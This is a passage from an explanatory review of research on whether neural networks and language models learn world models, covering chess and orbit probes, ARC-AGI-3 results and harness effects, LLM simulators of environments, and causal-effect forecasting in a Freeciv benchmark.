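Random training data does not always produce the safer network. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a network sound if its preferred move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 small networks on lists of chess moves. Those trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

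Balogh and Jelasity then matched the networks against a program that chose the legal moves most likely to draw an illegal reply. All 24 networks made illegal moves. One trained on 10 million random games did so in 97% of its games. Another, trained on 16 million human games, did so in just under 40% of games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

The network trained on human games looked much more dependable as long as play stayed close to its training games. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that it also steered games back towards familiar positions, because it had learned good moves as well as legal ones. Measuring accuracy on ordinary games could not have revealed this.

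They also found that, unlike in Othello-GPT, the board position a probe recovered had little apparent connection with the network's choice of move. Their evidence is less direct than that from the Othello interventions, because they read only the network's last layer and compared how the two tasks depended on it, without editing the represented board.

### From orbits to gravity

A world model should also help with tasks other than the one it was learned for. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which predicted the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them.

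Their method, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalises from very little data. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to settle on one kind of pattern when the data would fit many. The tester first specifies a world model, φ, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x. Next comes a small dataset D in which the answers depend only on the state. In Othello, for example, every board position gets a 0 or a 1 at random, and all the move lists that lead to that position share the label. The tester trains a copy of the network briefly on D, records its predictions m_D for new inputs, and repeats this with many datasets. Two quantities summarise the results:

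respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

A network that bases its answers on the board should give the same answer to two move lists that produce the same position, and should often give different answers when the positions differ. A network trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, although its top predictions were legal moves 99.9% of the time. It tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal moves, which makes sense for a network trained only to continue games. Together with the Othello interventions, this suggests that a network can use the board for one task without readily using it for another.

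For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where the planets would go next had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's force predictions for our own solar system were poor, even after it had seen 1% of the true values.

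They also trained it on forces from thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. As a check, they ran the search on a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law every time. The network seems to have relied on separate rules of thumb that worked in different parts of the data.

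A smaller experiment tested three reasoning models from mid-2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the force for the rest. The instructions called the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned force. The models' predictions were mostly poor across five solar systems, and none of the formulas fitted to them was Newton's law of gravitation.

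These models had been trained on a great deal of physics text, and the masses within one solar system do not change, so the correct rule was just a constant divided by the squared distance. The result therefore suggests that a model can learn a law and still fail to apply it where it holds. But the test used only five solar systems, and the models might have done better if told that the numbers were forces. Vafa and colleagues also could not run the full inductive bias probe, because they could not retrain these commercial models.

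### What led one network to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of specific design choices, and identifies three properties that a network needs to find Newton's law.

One is spatial smoothness. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each a separate token, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. It never fully learned this. In its representation of the coordinates, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, which makes it hard to work out a distance, let alone a force. Using fewer intervals helped, and so did giving the network continuous numbers.

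Representing positions as continuous numbers makes the predicted orbits unstable. Each predicted position becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to handle imperfect inputs.

Even then, the network did not represent Newton's forces precisely. With 100 past positions available, it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues limited it to the two most recent positions, it represented the force better than the ellipse, and the R² for force rose to about 0.999. They call this third property temporal locality. In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the present state of motion, which can be determined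 from two successive positions.

The network that fitted ellipses made the better predictions, so training for accuracy does not favor Newton's law of gravitation over Kepler's ellipses. A network that has not learned Newton's law may still have found real structure in planetary motion, as Kepler did.

Every simulated planet orbited a sun of the same mass, which made the experiment easier than the original. With suns of different masses, two positions would not be enough to predict a third, because the strength of the sun's pull would be unknown. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they were looking for when they chose the restriction. Their probes show that force can be read from the network, whereas the original study tested whether a network would apply the law to a new task.

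### What carries over to frontier models

The Connect-4 argument is about the test, so it applies to models of any size. If nearly every continuation is acceptable in ordinary cases, a high score on them is weak evidence about what the model represents. The taxi and chess results also show that long or unusual sequences can expose failures that ordinary ones do not.

The taxi networks' scores do not carry over to current models. Those networks learned only from compass directions and had to produce every turn without writing out any working. A current model has been trained on descriptions of Manhattan, can list its position after each turn, and may be given a map. In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), general-purpose language models that received the road network as text reconstructed routes about as well as Google Maps. Even so, GPT-4.1, the best of them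 at keeping a route connected, produced a fully connected path in only 76% of cases.

Written reasoning appears to make a large difference. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) found that only reasoning models did well at reaching a goal in a text-based environment. GPT-5 had few or no collisions, while conventional chat models, even large ones, almost never reached the goal.

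General-purpose language models have also scored low on the compression test, though the models tested are now old. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it judged further statements the same way for both sets only 21% of the time. The best of the eight, Qwen 1.5 110B, reached 53%.

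Such scores can exaggerate the problem, because one mismatch in up to five statements was enough to fail a pair. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Its two verdicts on a statement will match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and its verdicts on all five statements will match in only 0.82⁵, or 37%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's 21% corresponds to about 84% accuracy per statement, which is unreliable for such a simple puzzle but better than we would expect from a model with no grasp of the seating.

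Making models larger may not be enough to fix these weaknesses. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested networks built to forecast physical systems and found that larger versions were often better but sometimes worse, depending on the kind of physics. Failures in newer systems also remain hard to interpret. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) argues that a video-generating model may have learned the relevant physical law even when it shows an object moving wrongly, much as the random-walk network had learned its map.

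## Working out the rules of an unfamiliar environment

The taxi, chess and orbit networks learned their worlds from huge numbers of examples. A person who picks up an unfamiliar game often works out the rules in a few minutes by pressing buttons and watching what happens. If Mitchell is right that language models rely on a very large number of narrow rules, they should do badly at this. In spring 2026 the leading models failed almost completely, but by September one of them needed fewer moves than a typical person.

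### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test of this ability made up of 135 hand-made games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are used by the foundation to test commercial models, and 55 are reserved for a competition. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player isn't told what the shapes are, what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and the designers avoided anything that resembled an existing video game. The instructions for a language model say little more than that it is playing a game and should win.

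The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, and later levels combine several mechanisms. Random play can win a first level, and in one game, ls20, it does so about once in 355 tries. The designers checked that random play would not win the later levels.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. So the claim that humans can solve all the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

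The score depends on how many actions a player uses. If the median person who finished a level took h actions and the model took a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%, and one that takes twice as many as the person gets 25%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the last is worth five times as much as the first, and a model that clears only the first level at human pace gets 1/15, or about 7%, for the game. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A score near zero can therefore hide a few solved levels.

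### How the models of spring 2026 failed

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. Later that spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of these two models and their written reasoning. The foundation's staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

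In the most common failure, a model observed something correctly but never turned it into a rule. In the game cd82, the player has a container of paint and has to reproduce a target pattern shown in the top-left corner. One key turns the container and another dips it. The direction the container faces determines which side gets the paint, so the player should turn it to match the target and then dip. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had noted that the first key rotated the container, and by its sixth, it had seen the other key apply paint. It never combined these observations, and it scored 0% on the game. On Andreas's scale, it had filled in two entries of a lookup table but had no model it could use to choose its next move.

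Both models also mistook the games for superficially similar ones in their training data, which led them to test the wrong rules. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a falling-sand simulation, and it mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for the arcade game Breakout.

The third pattern was winning a level without learning the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push them, and Opus kept clicking on targets until the run ended. As with Connect-4, when almost any approach works, passing a task is little evidence of what the player has understood.

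Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 got similar scores in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory, often a false one, and acted on it. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game based on mirrored movement, it mentioned the mirror effect, then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### A harness that discarded the model's reasoning

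In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games that the foundation keeps for testing commercial models. OpenAI was puzzled because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, so its researchers checked what the harness was sending the model. They found that the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too.

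OpenAI then ran Sol in a setup that retained its reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

This changes how we should read the spring replays, in which GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. A model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily do that. But OpenAI ran the comparison on a newer model, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's failure came from the harness.

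According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that a standard set-up without any one company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. It also had evidence that harnesses can bring in human insight unnoticed. *ARC-AGI-3* describes early tests of harnesses that researchers built while looking at three of the public games. When tried on other games, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This objection is weaker against OpenAI's two settings, which contain nothing about these games or games in general.

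### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026 and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Both sets of scores are for the 55 games reserved for commercial models.

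| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best run in the Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up on a level. The foundation found that once a leading model had grasped how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, the foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they won.

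Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, both from November 2026, and GPT-6.2 at 100%. Scores are lower in the standard harness, and the models rank differently. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon, which reached 97.5% with its provider's adapter. Many smaller models still score poorly, including Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, at 2.8%.

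### The notes and programs Astra wrote

In its notes, Astra kept track of a game's objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compressed notation of its own. In one game with coloured parts that change length, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the numbers of two colours. Another line listed the coordinates of the cell to click for each operation. In a different game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and packed in more information.

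Notes like these are close to the running record that Marcus asks for, which the boxes experiment did not find in CodeLlama. But Astra's record is in text rather than inside the network.

In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to model the patrols. A further program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is a world model in the strong sense, because it can be run forward to see what an action would do. The human testers had no such tools, so these runs are not a fair comparison with people.

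*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes between a language model that writes a simulator as code and one that acts as the simulator itself. Code has the advantage of applying the rules the same way every time. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness called Schema around the code approach. The model has to write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against everything it has seen so far, and plan inside it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games in July 2026. This score is somewhat inflated, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

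### Where the earlier limit lay

The same model scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the same 25 games in three harnesses. Its weights did not change, so much of its apparent inability to learn new rules was a failure to retain or check what it had worked out. NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30% to 100%, in NVIDIA's agent system.

The Astra table supports this reading. Astra did much better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. The reading also fits the odd result that, in the standard harness, Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off than at low effort. Without hidden reasoning, the model probably does its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

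But memory was not the only limit. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% uses scores from two different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months. Even with its reasoning retained, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored almost 100% on a harder set. Astra was better at inferring rules, at writing down the ones that mattered, or both.

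Explicit records can also help a cheaper model perform well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this result to a combination of choices, including further training, rather than to any single one.

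Which figure is more relevant to a user depends on the product. OpenAI says ChatGPT and Codex retain reasoning and summarise long histories, so their users have a setup closer to the Provider Adapter. A hospital or law firm that connects the same model to its own software may have one closer to the standard harness without knowing it.

These results count against the prediction that language models will fail in sufficiently new situations, at least for the best models and this kind of novelty. However, a developer could train a model on thousands of imitation games. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. In one of them, for instance, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number although its instructions never said which colour each number stood for. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different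 from the public ones, which makes this shortcut harder but not impossible.

ARC Prize itself doesn't regard Astra as having human-level general intelligence, and it notes that the games are deterministic and closed. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. The player can also undo moves, and nothing happens while it thinks. By contrast, when a traveller has a swollen calf, a clot may move while the model is reasoning, and no one can undo a wrong decision.

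### Language models as simulators

Shops, websites and software tools are less tidy than the ARC games. In December 2025, about nine months before the Astra results, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can simulate such environments. The model receives the history of an interaction and the next action, and must predict the environment's response word for word. In an online shop, for example, it would have to produce the page that appears after a click.

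They compared large commercial models, which saw at most three examples, with two small open models that they trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions per environment. To test longer sequences, they let an agent carry out a whole task inside the simulation and then replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is

success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the agent working in the real environment

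and a ratio near 1 means that plans made in the simulation work about as well as plans made in reality.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Consistency ratio (trained Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Simple science experiments (SciWorld) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 49% | 71% | 0.92 |
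| Online shopping (WebShop) | 57% | 79% | 0.67 |
| Calls to software tools (StableToolBench) | 0% | 49% | not tested |

The commercial models' predictions were probably more accurate than their scores suggest, because a prediction with the right content counted as wrong if its wording differed from the expected answer. GPT-5's score on the science experiments rose from 13% to 49% after three examples, which may have taught it the expected wording as much as the rules. The ratios avoid this problem because they depend on whether the actions work.

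Performance dropped on shopping tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in 29% of them in the real environment, but in only 17% when it planned them in the simulation. A search can return any of a great many products, and the model could not predict which. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, almost all of that loss disappeared. The model was much better at predicting what would follow from a given page than what the page would contain.

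The simulators were also less dependable with agents unlike GPT-4o, which had produced their training data. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the consistency ratio in the shop fell to 0.16. In a smaller experiment on the science tasks, training on a mixture of agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. Varied training data had also helped the taxi networks, which learned a better map from random rides than from efficient ones.

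Even an imperfect simulator can help before an irreversible step. When agents had to simulate the checkout before paying, and pay only if the simulation predicted success, all of them completed more tasks. GPT-5's completion rate rose only slightly, from 51% to about 53%, and allowing many more checks did not reliably help.

### Keeping a world running

The shopping simulator had to predict one reply at a time. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the harder job of running a whole simulated world over many rounds. The results, published in September 2026, cover eight models, mostly small or mid-priced ones such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna.

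In the first part of the test, the model receives a story in instalments and has to make each event happen in the world's database. Suppose a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate. The courier has to arrive first, the card has to change hands even if the story doesn't mention it, and the guard has to use it. An open gate isn't enough on its own. One score counts the events and other required items the model got right, and another counts the relations of cause, order and timing between events.

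On the nine stories that all the models attempted, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 for events and from 0.51 to 0.74 for relations. The models did worse as the researchers provided less of the world in advance. The easiest version supplied the objects and everything they could do, while the hardest supplied only a map and left the models to create the rest. The average share of causal relations that the models got right dropped from 68% in the easiest version to 36% in the hardest, the steepest fall of any component.

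Moving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to a different harness made no significant difference. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness lies in the models. Their interpretation is plausible and doesn't conflict with the ARC results, because their experiment keeps the history of the model's actions from round to round, and they did not try a harness that discards it.

The second part asks models to predict how a world will develop, and a program compares each predicted value with the true one. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model predicted, and 1 is perfect. With the rules written out, five of the eight models scored between 0.56 and 0.72 without feedback. With only general descriptions of the rules, no model scored above 0.15. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models depend on rule text and have not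 mastered the dynamics. That seems too harsh for the condition with general descriptions, since nobody can predict an exact value from a description that leaves out the numbers. The models did better at predicting which rules would take effect.

In a fairer test of learning on the spot, the models had the same vague descriptions but acted in the world and saw what happened after each step. Their scores rose to between 0.16 and 0.53. But the average fell slightly over an episode, from 0.43 to 0.39, and we would expect it to rise if the models had been working out the missing rules. They seem to have used the feedback mainly to correct their understanding of the world's current state, although later stretches may also have been harder to predict. No model scored above 0.23 when predicting 48 time units ahead.

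Chen and colleagues did not test Astra or any other model that had mastered the ARC games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, so its trouble with a more complicated world is not surprising. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 35% on ARC-AGI-3, was the best at looking ahead but among the weaker models at keeping the stories in order.

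## Inferring hidden causes and predicting the effects of actions

Most of the tests so far measure how well a model predicts what will happen next. Someone making a decision also needs to know about things they can't observe and what their actions would change. The traveller with the swollen calf needs to know whether there is a clot and what treatment would do. A model can forecast well and still be bad at inferring hidden causes and predicting the effects of actions.

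### More police and more burglaries

Suppose several cities each had 1,000 burglaries last year. In half of them burglary is getting worse, so they hire 100 more police officers, and the next year each has 1,100 burglaries. Without the new officers, each would have had 1,200. The other cities hire nobody and stay at 1,000.

A model that has seen many such cities can forecast 1,100 burglaries for a city that hires and 1,000 for one that doesn't, and be right both times. This is extrapolation from what is observed, which researchers call association. But a mayor who subtracts one forecast from the other will conclude that 100 officers cause 100 extra burglaries, when in fact they prevent 100. The forecasts describe

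P(burglaries | the city hires)

which covers the cities that choose to hire. The mayor needs

P(burglaries | do(the city hires))

which is what would follow if a given city hired officers, whatever its reasons. Predicting this is called intervention prediction.

The mayor also has to infer the hidden cause of the rising figures. A gang may have moved in, or a new online form may have made burglaries easier to report. Both can produce the same graph, but extra officers would have a different effect in each case.

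*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) makes a similar point about elections and the economy. It also reports a partial remedy from forecasting researchers, who suggest asking for many forecasts that hold other circumstances fixed. Here, that would mean taking only cities where burglary was already getting worse, and comparing those that hired officers with those that did not. The forecaster has to know which circumstances matter, so one who has missed the hidden cause can still get the effect wrong.

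### Replaying a game with one change

Researchers can save a computer game, change one thing and run it again, which they can't do with a real city. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, published in October, did this with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade, do research and fight. They ran 475 games, each with three to ten computer-controlled civilisations, and chose four decision points in each, for a total of 1,900. At each point, a language model reads three reports on the state of the game, usually 40 turns apart, with a summary of events in between. It then answers three kinds of question.

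For association, the model forecasts eleven quantities, such as each civilisation's gold and number of cities, 60 to 300 turns ahead. It also estimates the chances of events such as the capture of a city. For hidden state, it ranks the civilisations by traits such as aggression, which the game stores as numbers but does not show, and works out hidden settings such as how often disasters strike.

To test intervention, Li and colleagues load a saved game and make one of eleven kinds of edit, such as destroying some cities, granting a technology or making one civilisation more aggressive. They run the game from that point with and without the edit, and take the difference in outcome as the real effect. They also try dummy edits that should matter little, such as raising aggression by 3 points when the real edit raises it by 90. The model forecasts the outcome with and without each edit, and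 the difference between the two forecasts is its predicted effect.

If d is the real effect on some quantity and d̂ is the predicted effect, the effect score is

C = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

where the sums run over all the outcomes that actually changed. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and a guess of "no effect" every time scores 0. Scores below −1 count as −1.

Suppose an edit changes the number of cities by +4, −2 and +2 in three games. Ignoring signs, the real changes add up to 8. A model that predicts +5, −2 and +1 is off by 1, 0 and 1, so it scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Another model predicts +10, −6 and +5. It gets every direction right but is off by 6, 4 and 3, so it scores 1 − 13/8, or about −0.63. A decision-maker would have had more accurate numbers by assuming the edit did nothing.

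### Good forecasts and poor estimates of effects

Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall index of the eleven models in the main comparison, at 29. An index of 0 corresponds to a set of simple baselines, and 100 is an estimated limit for a predictor that knows the game's rules and hidden state but not its future random events. GPT-5.6 Sol's index rose from 28 to 51 when it was given a manual of the game's rules, statistics from 447 other games, and tools for notes and calculations.

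The table gives results for games in which the model had access to reports on every civilisation. A quantity score of 0 means the forecast was no better than extending the recent trend.

| System | Index | Quantities | Traits ranked correctly | Settings identified | Direction of effect | Effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 0.33 | 54% | 48% | 65% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 0.27 | 56% | 50% | 63% | −0.60 |
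| Kimi K3 | 22 | 0.34 | 50% | 43% | 61% | −0.35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 19 | 0.37 | 50% | 44% | 57% | −0.25 |
| Sol with manual and tools | 51 | 0.37 | 56% | 70% | 76% | +0.13 |
| Simple guess | – | 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 0 |

GLM-5.3 forecast quantities as well as the expert-supported system did, but it ranked traits no better than chance. The trait test is very hard, though, and even a statistical method with detailed records of each civilisation's behaviour ordered only 59% of pairs correctly. The results on hidden settings are better evidence of a weakness, because a similar method identified 93% of the settings and no unaided model got above 50%.

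All eleven models had negative effect scores in these games. Across all three versions of the test, the only positive score from an unaided model was Opus 5's +0.01, when it saw the game from one civilisation's point of view. Most models did better than chance on the direction of effects, and Opus 5 got it right 65% of the time. That is not far below the score of about 71% that Li and colleagues estimate for someone who knew the true effect of every edit. Even that person would make mistakes, because random events also make two runs of a game differ.

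The models were much worse at predicting the size of an effect than its direction. Among predictions with the right direction, 17% to 35%, depending on the model, were more than twice the real effect, which made them less accurate than a guess of no effect. The index penalizes these errors only lightly because the bottom of its effect scale is −1. A program that always answered "no effect" would get 72% of the available credit for this component, compared with 66% for Opus 5.

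Li and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overreaction, since most models changed their forecasts about as much after dummy edits as after real ones. Inconsistency may also have contributed, because the models gave the two forecasts in separate answers, and any random variation between the answers counts as a predicted effect. The expert-supported system worked through its forecasts in order and kept notes, and its forecasts hardly changed after dummy edits. If inconsistency did contribute, some of the failure is due to unreliable answers rather than a poor grasp of causes. A mayor who asked about two policies in separate chats would have the same problem.

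The results do not cover the best models of late 2026, including the Claude Fable models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Li and colleagues report an index of 37 for GPT-6 Astra, higher than Opus 5's, but on only 60 decision points and outside the main comparison. To limit costs, they ran Opus 5 and Sol at medium reasoning effort on 190 of the 1,900 decision points. Astra also outperformed Sol by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-3, so the index of 29 probably understates what the newest models can do in Freeciv.

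### Advice to a playing agent

To test whether such predictions are useful, Li and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, play one civilisation for 150 turns in each of 76 games. Its average score was 157 when playing alone, 164 with forecasts and advice from a second copy of itself, and 161 with advice from Kimi K3. Both gains could be due to chance, since their 95% intervals run from −4 to +17 points and from −9 to +15.

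A second experiment tested single decisions in 36 games. The agent made a plan, revised it either alone or with advice from one of four models, and carried out each version four times for 20 turns. Compared with the agent's own revision, plans revised with advice from Sol scored 1.4 points higher on average, and those with advice from Opus 5 scored 1.3 higher. Advice from Flash-Next made almost no difference (+0.2), and advice from Kimi K3 lowered the score by 0.7. All four intervals include zero. Kimi K3 was the best of the four at association, so forecasting skill was a poor guide to the quality of advice here, although four advisers are too few to establish a pattern.

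In the most successful case that Li and colleagues describe, the agent had nine cities, 83 gold and an enemy fleet nearby. A calculator gave a 100% chance of losing two undefended cities, and the agent planned to abandon them and buy nothing. Opus 5 pointed out that the figure was the chance of losing a city if the enemy attacked it, not the chance of an attack, and recommended spending the gold on one defender in the most exposed city. With the revised plan, the agent kept an average of 3.75 cities instead of 1.75 and scored 22 points more. Opus 5's forecast was still far too optimistic. It gave the original plan an 80% chance of scoring between 132 and 174, but the actual scores were 83 to 111.

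In another case, the agent had eight cities and 665 gold, and planned to concentrate on research. Sol put the chance of losing any city at 7%, but still recommended extra defences and an earlier tax rise if money ran low. The agent followed the advice and raised taxes sooner than Sol had suggested. No city fell under either plan, and the advised plan scored 8 points less because it produced less research. Sol had estimated the danger reasonably well but misjudged how much the precautions would reduce research.

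Li and colleagues picked both cases after seeing the results, so the cases illustrate how advice can help or harm, but not how often it does. A further comparison suggests that the models were better at proposing options than at choosing between them. When the researchers tried out all the plans and kept the one that did best, including the advisers' plans added 2.4 points in later runs (95% interval 0.8 to 4.2). Choosing by the advisers' forecasts alone brought no clear gain. A mayor has to rely on the forecasts because he or she cannot try out each policy first.

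### Writing the situation down as a program

A model could instead write out its assumptions as a program that a person can inspect and a planner can run. Li and colleagues tried this with Sol at 30 decision points, and the model's effect score rose from −0.53 to −0.24. Weaker models did worse when they wrote programs. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from −0.41 to −0.64.

A program can run without errors and still describe the wrong situation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (November 2026) asked five models to turn written descriptions into formal games, which had to list the players, the possible states, the actions, and the probability that each action leads to each new state. The researchers had written reference versions of nine simple games. Of the 135 programs the models produced for these games, 134 ran and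 were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly.

Djaffal and colleagues scored partial matches by combining the share of the reference's structure that the program reproduced with the share of the program's structure that the reference supported. The average score was 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Opus 5's programs all ran, but they had the lowest average, 0.17, because they added so much unsupported structure. In a bidding game with two permitted bids, Opus 5 introduced four, although the instructions ruled out inventing any, and one of its versions had 101 states. A planner that used this program would choose among strategies that don't exist in the real game.

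Some of the low scores understate the models' ability. The comparison penalises differences in how finely two descriptions divide up a situation, even when both are sound. One test case that the researchers wrote by hand scored only 0.68. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning for these games and gave the models only a description to work from, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 an agent could test its program against the game itself.

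The results for everyday situations are harder to explain away. In one, an office support robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, without evidence. With the scene set in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a version in which the robot could go from reviewing the evidence to acting in two steps. With the scene set in a Native American community in the United States, its version had a chain of 16 states. Automated checks for required content barely detected such changes. Djaffal and colleagues have not yet had people judge whether any of the changes were justified, and they generated only one version per setting, so some of the difference may be random. But anyone who used the program to work out the robot's options would get different answers depending on the country.

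### Forecasts of real events

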